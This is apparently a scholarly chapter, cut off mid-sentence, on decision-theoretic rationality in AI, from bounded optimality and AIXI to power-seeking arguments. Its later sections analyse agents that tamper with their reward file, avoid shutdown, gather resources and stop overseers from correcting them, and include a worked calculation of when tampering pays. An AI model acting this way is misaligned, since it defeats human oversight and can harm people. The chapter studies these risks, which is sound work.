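A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said he had wanted a definition of intelligence that was sure to have a solution, because a field that tried to build utility maximisers would make no progress even in chess. Such a solution may still be impossible to find in practice. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. One of these plays the best tournament chess possible on that computer, but Russell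 and Subramanian acknowledged that they could not yet say which.

### A quick program and an exact one

They could find the best program in simpler cases. In one of their examples, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action, and the slower ones give better results. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it comes, the machine acts on the best answer it has finished, and scores nothing if it has finished none. Suppose we add a fourth procedure that always finds the perfect answer but needs nine seconds.

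| Procedure | Seconds needed | Worth of its answer | Chance of finishing | Value when run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Rough | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Exact | 9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The rough procedure is worth two and a half times as much as the exact one. The machine could also run the crude procedure first and then the rough one. It would act on the crude answer if the deadline fell between two and seven seconds, and on the rough answer if it fell later. This sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the rough procedure alone, and no other sequence is worth more.

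If the designer doubles the speed of the machine, the exact procedure needs only 4.5 seconds. Its value rises to 0.55, and it becomes the best program. It is also the best on the slow machine if she knows the deadline will come at exactly ten seconds. Whether a program is bounded-optimal therefore depends on its machine and its environment.

Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm for finding the best sequence of procedures and tried it on a simulated mail sorter. The sorter had 40 neural networks for reading postcodes. The fastest read about 59 per cent of letters correctly, and one that took five times as long read about 99 per cent. Letters arrived at irregular intervals, and the sorter rejected a letter if the next one came before any network had finished. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same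 hardware.

This modest result comes from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, but it shows that the standard can guide a design when the designer can list the candidate procedures and measure each one. The result also depends on how she weighs accuracy against speed and rejected letters. Doyle had warned that decision theory does not prescribe such weights. He cited a counterpart of Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem, under which any method of combining criteria that meets certain reasonable conditions lets one criterion decide every outcome.

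Russell and Subramanian suggested that AI could be usefully characterised as the study of bounded optimality, though they admitted that this characterisation might not last. They also defined a looser version that ignores constant-factor differences in speed, as the usual measures of an algorithm's efficiency do. In their 2023 survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi judge bounded optimality the best of the four frameworks but report that the field still has no single definition of a rational agent.

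### An agent and its designer

If the designer does the choosing, it is not obvious that we should call the machine rational. Tash, who worked at Berkeley and thanked Russell for comments, argued that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer. An agent with limited resources is an algorithm running at a certain speed, and "choice" may be an unnatural word for what it does. The designer selects that algorithm from the ones she could have built, and her selection is what decision theory can assess.

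He noted that bounded optimality moves the calculation to the designer without removing it. Finding the best program for speed chess can be as hard as finding the ideal strategy. The designer also has limited time, so we can ask whether she spent it rationally, which raises the original problem again.

One solution would be to give the machine an upper level that does the designer's job of deciding what the lower level computes. Tash tested this idea on an example that the philosopher Ian Hacking had published in 1967. An agent must bet on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger, and it can either multiply or guess. Suppose a wrong bet loses a dollar and multiplying costs the equivalent of two cents. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of its guess, guessing has an expected loss of ten cents, so it should multiply. If it is 99 per cent sure, the expected loss is one cent,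 so it should guess.

The upper level makes this comparison without knowing the products or counting the effort of the comparison itself, because somebody decided that it could ignore them. Hacking thought that each further level would have less to do, until the effort was too small to matter. Tash replied that the rule for deciding whether to multiply is already more complicated to specify than multiplying or guessing, and that choosing this rule from all the possible ones is harder still. A person outside the machine eventually has to settle what the top level leaves out. Tash concluded that neither an agent nor a designer can apply the standard of rationality to itself. We can assess the designer only from outside, by treating her as an agent.

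Suppose the ferry machine with its 25-knot rule sends a boat into a storm. The machine did what its program made it do, so the question for decision theory is whether the designer could have given it a better rule, considering what she knew and how long she had to look. Tash drew a similar conclusion about responsibility: when a person is the designer and a machine is the agent, we most naturally ascribe the commitments to the person.

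Tash used the same idea to answer critics of AI. Hubert Dreyfus, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had argued that people respond directly to their situations, whereas machines follow formal representations. He replied that every limited agent, including the engineer, acts without full justification. An agent counts as a formal, rational system only under someone else's description, and we can describe people that way too.

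The regress is a convincing argument against complete self-justification but a weaker one against partial self-assessment, which people often manage when they notice that a habit works badly for them. A machine could do the same within limits set by its designer, and Tash accepted that an upper level can make an agent more flexible. Doyle saw the same regress and observed that most systems stop it with well-chosen defaults at the first or second level.

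Treating rationality as a relation does not ensure that the designer has written down the right U. Russell doubted that designers could specify objectives completely and correctly, so he later proposed machines that are uncertain about the true objective.

### Pollock's OSCAR

Bounded optimality judges a program by its average results. John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, thought this suited only some artificial agents, which he divided into two kinds. A *goal-oriented* agent, such as the mail sorter would be, has a narrow task, and how it does the task matters little. An *anthropomorphic* agent helps people think by drawing conclusions and making decisions for them, so it must reason in ways that are rational by human standards.

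Pollock (2000), in *Rational cognition in OSCAR*, held that every decision and conclusion of an anthropomorphic agent must be rational. He considered treating such an agent as goal-oriented, with the goal of deciding rationally. The designer would then need a measure of the agent's success, and Pollock doubted that anyone could construct one. Even if someone did, the measure would not explain what rationality is, because it would have to measure the rationality of individual decisions.

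Russell held nearly the opposite view, that no notion of a rational *action* makes sense for a machine with limited computing power. On his view, we can ask only which configuration would do best on average over the problems the machine will face. Suppose a medical program gives excellent advice to 999 patients and absurd advice to one. It could still be bounded-optimal, if every program that handled the thousandth case better did worse on the others. But the thousandth patient's doctor has to decide whether to follow the advice, so she needs to know whether this conclusion follows from this evidence, and she can't learn that from the program's high average. Pollock's requirement seems right for a machine whose users must weigh its reasons, though it doesn't let the designer accept a rare lapse in exchange for a general improvement.

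OSCAR was Pollock's own attempt at an anthropomorphic agent. The project was ambitious, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*. One of his books on it was titled *How to Build a Person*, and he coined the word "artilect" for the artificial intellect he had in mind. His later account, *OSCAR*, described a fully implemented architecture that drew largely on his philosophical work on knowledge and practical reasoning.

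Pollock started from the premise that a generally intelligent agent is ignorant of most matters of fact. It can't wait until it has a probability for everything, so OSCAR reasoned defeasibly, drawing conclusions that it could later withdraw. Such an agent may see a red-looking box and conclude that the box is red. If it then learns that a red lamp is shining on the box, it should drop that conclusion, even though it has no evidence that the box is any other colour. OSCAR's defeasible reasoner ran on top of a program for ordinary deductive logic.

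Pollock used a theory of rationality as the specification for OSCAR, although the theory was his own and differed from the economists'. He also had a philosophical motive for writing the program, since he held that a theory of rationality can be correct only if somebody could implement it. Running OSCAR showed that his theory was at least complete enough to run, although a program can also carry out a bad theory perfectly well. Putnam, by contrast, had used an imaginary machine to show that a theory could not do what was claimed for it. Pollock also addressed the limits that concerned Russell, and his 2006 book, *Thinking about Acting*, aimed to produce a theory of decision for agents with realistic resources.

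### Robots without a theory of choice

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, doubted that a robot needed to reason about its choices. In 1986 he described a control system made of layers that connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. The next made it wander, and the one above that sent it towards distant places it could detect. No layer compared expected utilities or kept a full model of the room, because Brooks thought a robot could look at the world again instead of consulting a stored model of it.

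Those who favoured the economic theory could account for such robots. Doyle classed them with the soldier who ducks, as combinations of habits that people had tailored to produce good results in a range of circumstances. Russell and Subramanian defined agents by what they do, to leave room for Brooks's view that a system can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. A program made entirely of reflexes could be the bounded-optimal one for a robot's hardware.

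This reply answers the claim that Brooks refuted the theory as a design standard, but it is easy to make. Doyle noted that for any history of behaviour we can apparently find preferences that make every action in it rational. Calling a robot implicitly rational therefore tells us little unless someone has said beforehand what counts as success. The utility function U specifies this, but Brooks did not choose his layers by maximising a utility function. He built robots, watched them move about and added to them. His success suggests that an engineer can do without the theory even as a standard, at least for tasks as simple as getting around a room.

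In 1997 a British workshop on multi-agent systems, in which several artificial agents interact, held a panel on the subject. *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), the published version of the panel, contains the bluntest dissent of the period. Cristiano Castelfranchi, of the Italian National Research Council, maintained that decision theory, correctly understood, is an empty shell because it does not specify the agent's motives. He accused economists of agreeing that this was obvious and then forgetting it, and argued that a designer who borrowed their framework was therefore likely to import selfishness and the pursuit of profit with it.

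Castelfranchi added that even without these imports the theory was not necessary for building rational or adaptive agents. He described a utility maximiser as surveying every goal it knows of and putting its effort wherever the return is highest. He preferred an agent that starts from the particular things it wants, looks for ways to get them, and considers only the goals that its present situation activates. The two designs can behave differently, even though a utility function can give a goal any weight the designer likes, because an agent that considers only some of its goals will sometimes pass over an opportunity that a maximiser would take. Castelfranchi thought that considering fewer goals usually made an agent more efficient.

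James Doran, of the University of Essex, studied artificial societies, which are groups of simple programs that researchers run to study social processes. He wanted a theory of societies that did not put rationality first, and hoped to learn from experiments which concepts it needed. But he also held that what an agent should represent internally depends on the other agents, the surroundings and whatever the experimenter wants to maximise. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's standard, applied to a whole society.

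Ken Binmore, the economist on the panel, defended the theory. He replied that economists already modelled limited agents as simple machines and penalised them for extra complexity. He also argued that a society's conventions are best understood as equilibria, arrangements in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, and that one cannot define an equilibrium without a theory of individual action.

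The panel also discussed how to make agents serve a group, and Castelfranchi described two methods. One is to reward or punish an agent's actions without changing its motives, as a pollution tax does with industry. The other is to give it motives such as sympathy and altruism, through learning or by design, so that it will make sacrifices for the group and still be rational given those motives. Binmore thought that no workable society could rely on its members being saints. But a designer has more control over an artificial agent's motives than a society has over its members' motives. Castelfranchi proposed experiments to find out which method works better, and in which situations.

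## AIXI and the argument that an ideal agent would be dangerous, 2000–2024

Russell and Subramanian looked for a standard of rationality that a real program could meet. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter instead asked what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computation. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines such an agent, called AIXI, in a single formula, but no computer can run it. Other writers later argued that an ideally rational agent would probably be dangerous, because almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

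In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess easy, but not perfect driving. A chess program could search every line of play, whereas nobody had stated exactly what problem a driver solves. He offered AIXI as a general statement of such problems. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act once it has probabilities, and Hutter took these from Solomonoff induction.

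### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it. Imagine a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and write a random program for it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defines the probability of a sequence x as the chance that the machine's output starts with x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

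M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output starts with x

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Every computable explanation therefore starts with some weight, and simpler ones start with more.

To make a prediction, we discard the programs that contradict the data and compare the weights of the rest. Suppose only three programs fit the balls drawn from an urn so far. The first is 10 bits long and prints "black" next, and the other two, which are 12 and 13 bits long, print "white". Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the probability of black is 8/11, or about 0.73.

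A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that this hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

Nobody can calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing the next item, and no general procedure can identify them all. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M rises towards the true value, but nobody can determine how close it is.

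### The AIXI formula

Hutter's agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent sends an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can by the last cycle, m. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

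The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- U is the universal machine, and each q is a program that might be running the environment. The last sum takes every program that would answer the actions a_1 to a_m with exactly these observations and rewards, and weights it by its length.
- The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might return, and each max assumes that the agent will then pick its best action.
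- The argmax at the front selects the action with the highest resulting score.

Suppose only one cycle is left and AIXI must pull one of two levers. Three programs fit everything it has observed. A 5-bit program pays 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, while a 6-bit and a 7-bit program do the reverse. The left lever scores 1/32, which is 4/128, and the right scores 1/64 + 1/128, which is 3/128, so AIXI pulls the left lever. This is the same calculation as in the boat example, with programs as the possible states of the world.

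The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of cycles. If the agent has two actions and the environment four possible responses, there are more than 10^18 possible histories of 20 cycles, and each requires a sum over infinitely many programs.

Hutter claimed there were strong arguments for regarding AIXI as the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible". One is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one. Another is that AIXI's formula maximises average reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of an agent's intelligence in 2007, so AIXI gets the highest possible score on their measure.

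*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the idea behind AIXI, that optimal intelligence may be just optimal induction combined with optimal decision-making. On this view AIXI might be a design standard, though engineers can't follow it exactly as a specification. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), a survey, calls AIXI a yardstick for any practical approach to general AI.

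### Versions that computers can run

Hutter also described AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each one t steps of computation per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its value, and AIXItl uses only programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate this value. It needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, or more than 10^30 × t when l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters.

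In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that look only at recent events, and replaced exhaustive planning with a random sample of possible futures. Using the same general method for each game, and without being told the rules, the system learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

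This showed that the formula can lead to a working design, but the games were tiny and the restricted predictors lacked the universality that distinguished AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reported that experiments with computable approximations had confirmed the theory's optimality claims, as far as limited experiments could.

### Bad priors

Someone must choose AIXI's universal machine, and that choice fixes the agent's starting credences, or *prior*, even though AIXI was supposed to have no adjustable parameters. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can permanently ruin the agent.

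They start from any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", and construct a universal machine whose prior favours one particular environment. That environment is normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but after the first departure the reward is zero forever. They call this outcome hell and the prior *dogmatic*.

Suppose the prior gives the hell environment a weight of 10/11 and everything else 1/11. The agent has learned that the left lever gives an average reward of 0.2. The right lever would give 0.9, but the agent has never tried it. The agent values the left lever at 0.2 and the right lever at no more than 1/11, about 0.09, because it believes the right lever will most likely give nothing. So it keeps pulling the left lever. That lever gives the same results in the hell environment as in the normal ones, so nothing the agent observes lowers its credence in the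 hell environment.

Carnap's λ mattered less as evidence came in, because the draws from the urn did not depend on what the robot believed. AIXI chooses its own evidence, so a bad starting belief can keep it from making the observations that would correct that belief. In sequence prediction, a dogmatic AIXI may get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Another construction, for agents with a fixed lifetime, uses a machine whose programs must all begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions in every cycle. When AIXI averages over all such strings, every action has the same expected reward, so every policy counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

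These results also undermine the claims about optimality. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure, and with a suitable choice of machine for the measure, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart either, because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival policy does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point. In another environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step if it took the given policy's action at that point, and 0 at every later step if it did not. The rival does worse there, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

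Hutter had already written in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that the main problem was to find a notion of optimality strong enough to be interesting but still achievable by some agent. One candidate requires an agent's average performance to approach the best possible in the long run. AIXI does not meet this requirement, but agents with an added drive to explore can. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts on it for a while.

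Leike and Hutter note that their exploring agent must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can even satisfy the long-run requirement by falling into a trap it can't escape, because it then does as well as any agent could inside the trap. Few designers would want either behavior in a machine that works near people.

The universal Turing machines that give AIXI a bad prior are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Even with a bad prior, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, and Bayesian agents of the same kind do well in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still be a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of machine. Anyone who argues that a faithful implementation would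 be dangerously competent therefore has to assume that its designer chose a sensible prior.

### An agent outside its world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computers connected by two tapes. Each has working memory that the other cannot read or change. A real agent has no such protection. Its processor is part of the environment and draws power from it, and the agent's own actions can damage the processor.

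AIXI cannot discover this by learning. Its hypotheses about the environment are programs, and AIXI is uncomputable, so no hypothesis can contain it. It can consider a program in which a metal box goes dark and the rewards stop, but not one in which the box is doing AIXI's own calculations. The formula also takes a max at every later cycle, which assumes that the agent will keep choosing perfectly whatever happens to the box. AIXI would therefore evaluate removing a circuit from its own processor as if its later choices would be unimpaired. AIXItl has a similar problem because it takes about t × 2^l steps to examine programs that take only t, so it requires more computation than any program it examines.

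Whether AIXI treats its own death as good or bad depends on the range of its rewards. Leike and Hutter allow for environments that stop returning anything, which we can interpret as the agent's death. After that point, nothing is added to the agent's total reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, death is therefore at least as bad as any other future, but if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, it is at least as good as any other. In the boat decision, subtracting 1 from every utility would not have changed the choice. AIXI's definition by itself therefore gives no general reason to expect the agent to protect itself, and the agent may not recognise the hardware it would need to protect.

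### Control of the reward

AIXI can, however, form hypotheses about where its rewards come from. Hutter expected people to provide them. He thought humans would eventually be the environment the agent communicated with, and would want to dictate what was good and wrong.

Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, a reply to Hutter on an internet mailing list, argued that some part of the environment has to judge what the agent has done. Unless that part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent may find a way to get the reward without achieving anything, much as people do with drugs. Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent and giving it goals about the state of the world instead of its own inputs. Such goals would also explain how people can care about what happens after they die. He thought such an agent would be very difficult to design, because the designer would need a theory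 of what goes on inside arbitrary programs.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that an agent that learns its goal from rewards cannot tell whether the goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal represents. Suppose passengers rate a ferry service each day, a clerk enters the average in a file, and a scheduling machine receives that number as its reward. The machine could form two hypotheses: its reward depends on passengers' satisfaction, or it depends on the number in the file. Both fit every ordinary day equally well, and no observation can refute the second, because the machine receives whatever number is in the file.

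A machine that values information has reason to test whether its reward depends on the file. Suppose 1,000 days remain, and honest scheduling earns 0.8 a day. The machine could spend one day changing the file. If the reward depends on the file, the machine will then earn 1 a day, for a total gain of about 200. If not, it loses one day's reward of 0.8. The test is therefore worthwhile if the machine's credence in the file hypothesis is above about 0.004. The surveyor's report in the boat example was worth buying for a similar reason.

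Once the machine controls the file, the main threat to its future reward is that somebody will take control back. Extra resources can always make this slightly less likely, and nothing else increases its total reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the paper as arguing that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In a popular article, Cohen and Hutter suggested that so few groups were trying to build such agents that it might be possible to persuade them to pursue safer directions.

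The argument applies to an agent that generates hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans far ahead, can test the file hypothesis without giving up much reward, and starts without a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended. These are strong conditions, but AIXI with an ordinary prior meets most of them by definition. An agent that cares only about today's reward would gain much less from seizing the file. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as one of several possible remedies, but they have concerns about each. The argument also assumes that the agent pursues reward. AIXI does, but agents that people train with rewards may not.

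### The argument from harmful goals

The reward argument concerns one way of giving an agent a goal. A more general argument applies to any agent that maximises expected utility:

1. A formal theory of rationality accepts any utility function.
2. Under most utility functions, resources and continued operation are useful, so a capable agent will pursue them.
3. Human values are hard to write down, so the function that designers supply will probably leave out something important.
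4. Therefore a capable agent that faithfully implements the theory is likely to act against people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a strong version of the first premise. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, intelligence and goals are independent, so an agent could have any level of intelligence and want only to make paperclips. Expected utility theory does not classify that goal as irrational, but Bostrom goes further and holds that such a mind is possible. We cannot infer from either claim how likely it is that somebody will build one.

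The second premise goes back to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom lists several things that are useful for a wide range of goals, including survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Philosophers call these *instrumental goals* because the agent wants them as means to something else. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible can use more computers, can't calculate if someone switches it off, and might regard people as a threat or as raw material even if it isn't hostile to them. But this example also relies on the unstated assumption that the agent is powerful enough to take what it needs from people who object.

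### Counting the end states

A small example shows why an agent with a random utility function might tend to avoid shutdown. The agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to shutdown, and the second lets it pick any of three other end states. We know nothing about its utility function, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are behind the second door, so a rational agent chooses that door three times in four.

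The agent avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one outcome and most random utility functions rank some other outcome higher, not because any part of this calculation gives it a desire to survive. But the figure depends on how we set up the case. In the following table, utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Version of the case | Chance that the second door is better |
|---|---|
| Three end states, independent utilities | 3/4 |
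| Ten end states, independent utilities | 10/11 |
| Three end states that the agent always values equally | 1/2 |
| Three end states, and the agent can also choose between three kinds of shutdown | 1/2 |
| Three end states, but keeping them open costs 0.25 | about 1/2 |
| Three end states, and shutdown leads to an even lottery over very many futures | about 7/8 |

In the last version, the expected utility of shutdown is close to 0.5 because good and bad futures cancel out. The second door is better unless all three of its end states fall below that value.

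In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (first version 2019). The paper deals with environments that have a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and how its actions lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. For any such function, Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If the options behind one action include a matching copy of the options behind another, the action with more options is optimal in at least as many of these shuffles as the other.

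In the case of the two doors, the four outcomes might have utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes, and in 18 of them the 0.9 is behind the second door. This gives three quarters again, without assuming that someone drew the utilities at random. The theorem covers many environments in which someone can shut the agent down, particularly when the agent is patient enough to care only about its long-run average reward.

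"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" measures an agent's *power* in a state by how well it could do from there on average over many reward functions. The paper also shows that this definition does not guarantee a link between power and optimal action. In one of its examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east to a state with a power of 2/3, but north is not more likely to be optimal. Something similar can happen in a house where one door opens directly onto two rooms and another opens onto a corridor leading to those two rooms and a third. Although the corridor gives access to more rooms, two times in three the best room is one of the first two, and an agent that dislikes delay will then take the first door.

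The theorem assumes that agents act optimally, which no real agent does. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to agents that are close to optimal. If one action leads to much more power than another, the small losses from imperfect choices do not reverse the difference.

But we can't infer from either version which reward functions designers will choose. The theorem gives every shuffle equal weight, including the many that nobody would want. A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown may be able to find one of the six favourable assignments on purpose.

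### Gallow's reply

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the second premise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he supposes that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants for the sake of argument that she has desires and that we should treat them as random draws from all possible ones, then asks whether rationality alone makes some of her choices more likely than others.

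Gallow first separates two claims that Bostrom's statement combines. Even if having resources would help Sia, it does not follow that she will pursue them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* makes the same distinction. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him too, but he values his time more than the money, so he does not try to become a billionaire. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would be irrational. The table's row with a cost of 0.25 shows that even a modest cost can cancel the advantage of having more options.

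If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more than two acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results she can predict. The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, and such averages are rarely extreme. An act with one certain outcome is therefore more likely to rank highest, and also more likely to rank lowest. Gallow doubts that this supports Bostrom's list. A more intelligent Sia would make choices that the present Sia can't foresee, so the results of improving herself may be less predictable than those of staying as she is.

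Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices, and one is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that would make her choose a. Keeping her desires gets her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gets her a single fixed outcome. If the outcomes' utilities are random and independent, keeping her desires is better two times in three.

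The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one game, Sia can each day take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next prize. With five prizes, she can be expected to pass up the first one four times in five. The two doors work the same way, so Gallow's model confirms that effect. But he denies that it amounts to a drive for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to favour any plan and sticks to the one she picks, she will very probably play, because playing allows more choices later, even though it may well kill her.

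Gallow concludes that these three biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the second premise. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks what it means for resources to "promote" a goal, and finds that neither of two existing accounts supports the conclusion that an ideal agent would be dangerous. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting the means to anything it wants. This seems right about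 the ordinary rule that we should take the means to our ends, but it is less convincing about a maximiser of expected utility, which uses its present utility function to compare a future in which that function changes with one in which it does not.

Gallow's argument is weak where it moves from comparing pairs of plans to comparing kinds of plan. In any pair, each plan may be equally likely to be the better one, but most of the plans that could be best overall may still begin with the same step, such as building better tools. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of his draft, Gallow accepted that Sia would have some bias towards such a step because more plans contain it. He said she would also have some bias against it because its results are less predictable, and he did not know which bias would be stronger.

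Gallow's assumption of independence is also doubtful. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips will probably value one with a million and one, so more steel helps it in nearly every world it cares about. Gallow answered such objections by asking which probabilities over desires he should use instead. Carnap had a similar problem choosing starting probabilities for his robot. Without some facts about how an agent gets its goals, there is no neutral way to say what "most" utility functions favour.

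### Which premises survive

The first premise is true as a claim about the theory. Bostrom's stronger thesis is also plausible, at least for agents like AIXI, whose formula works the same way with any reward. But orthogonality implies only that harmful goals are possible. Gallow sets aside the objection that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. This objection seems important for real systems.

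The second premise holds only in a weaker form. More resources and time are useful for many goals, and random goals favour keeping options open in some decisions. Whether a particular agent pursues these things depends on its alternatives, the drawbacks and what its utility function rewards. The premise is least convincing for an agent with a short task and most convincing for a powerful agent with an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of π for as long as possible, when people can do little to make pursuing resources disadvantageous.

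The third premise looks sound for utility functions that people write by hand. Cohen and colleagues give reason to think that, under their assumptions, replacing the written function with rewards doesn't remove the difficulty. But the premise is incomplete, because leaving something out of a utility function does harm only if the agent's best plan damages what was left out. For example, a ferry scheduler can safely ignore how the coffee on board tastes, because the schedule doesn't affect the taste.

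The general conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because "likely" in the fourth line depends on facts about how designers and training processes select goals, which formal theories of rationality don't contain. But a conditional warning does follow, because the theory gives an agent no reason to spare the people around it if the agent is much more capable than they are, plans over long periods and has an open-ended goal that omits something they need.

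### Harm from the theory and harm from the goal

We can trace the source of a harm by keeping the goal fixed and changing the theory, or the other way round. Suppose a designer tests rules for a ferry with a utility function that penalizes delays but not accidents. She chooses the rule "always sail", and a boat sinks. The machine followed this crude rule and calculated nothing, so the fault lies with the utility function. A bad goal can therefore cause harm when a theory is used as a design standard, just as it can when the theory is used as a specification.

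A medical machine could have exactly the right goal, curing patients, and still do harm if it started with a dogmatic prior. It could keep prescribing a drug that cures one patient in five and never try one that would cure nine in ten. This harm would arise because the theory allows freedom in the agent's starting beliefs, and the agent follows a rule that lets it avoid evidence against them.

When a machine seizes the file that holds its ratings, the fault lies in how the theory is connected to the goal, because AIXI's formula defines success as a number that arrives from outside. An agent that chose by the same rule but assigned utilities to states of the ferry service, along the lines Dai suggested, would gain nothing by changing the file. However, its designer would have to specify exactly what a good ferry service is.

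The theory adds most to the danger when someone tries to correct a mistake. If the "always sail" machine only follows its rule, the harbour master can replace it after the first accident. A capable maximiser with the same utility function would anticipate what she would do. If she is likely to cancel sailings in bad weather and the machine can stop her, its utility function gives it a reason to stop her before the first storm.

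## What an agent should do and which agent to build, 2009–2026

A capable machine may predict the harbour master's actions, but she may also be able to predict the machine's, for example by running a copy of its program. Expected utility theory alone does not settle how an agent should choose when someone has already predicted its choice. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by the effects it would have, while *evidential decision theory* evaluates it by everything it would be evidence for. A designer also has to decide which kind of agent to build, and her answer can differ from her view of how that agent should choose.

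### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has already filled the boxes and left.

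Suppose a designer sends a machine to make this choice. A machine that takes only the opaque box, a *one-boxer*, finds the million unless the predictor has made a mistake:
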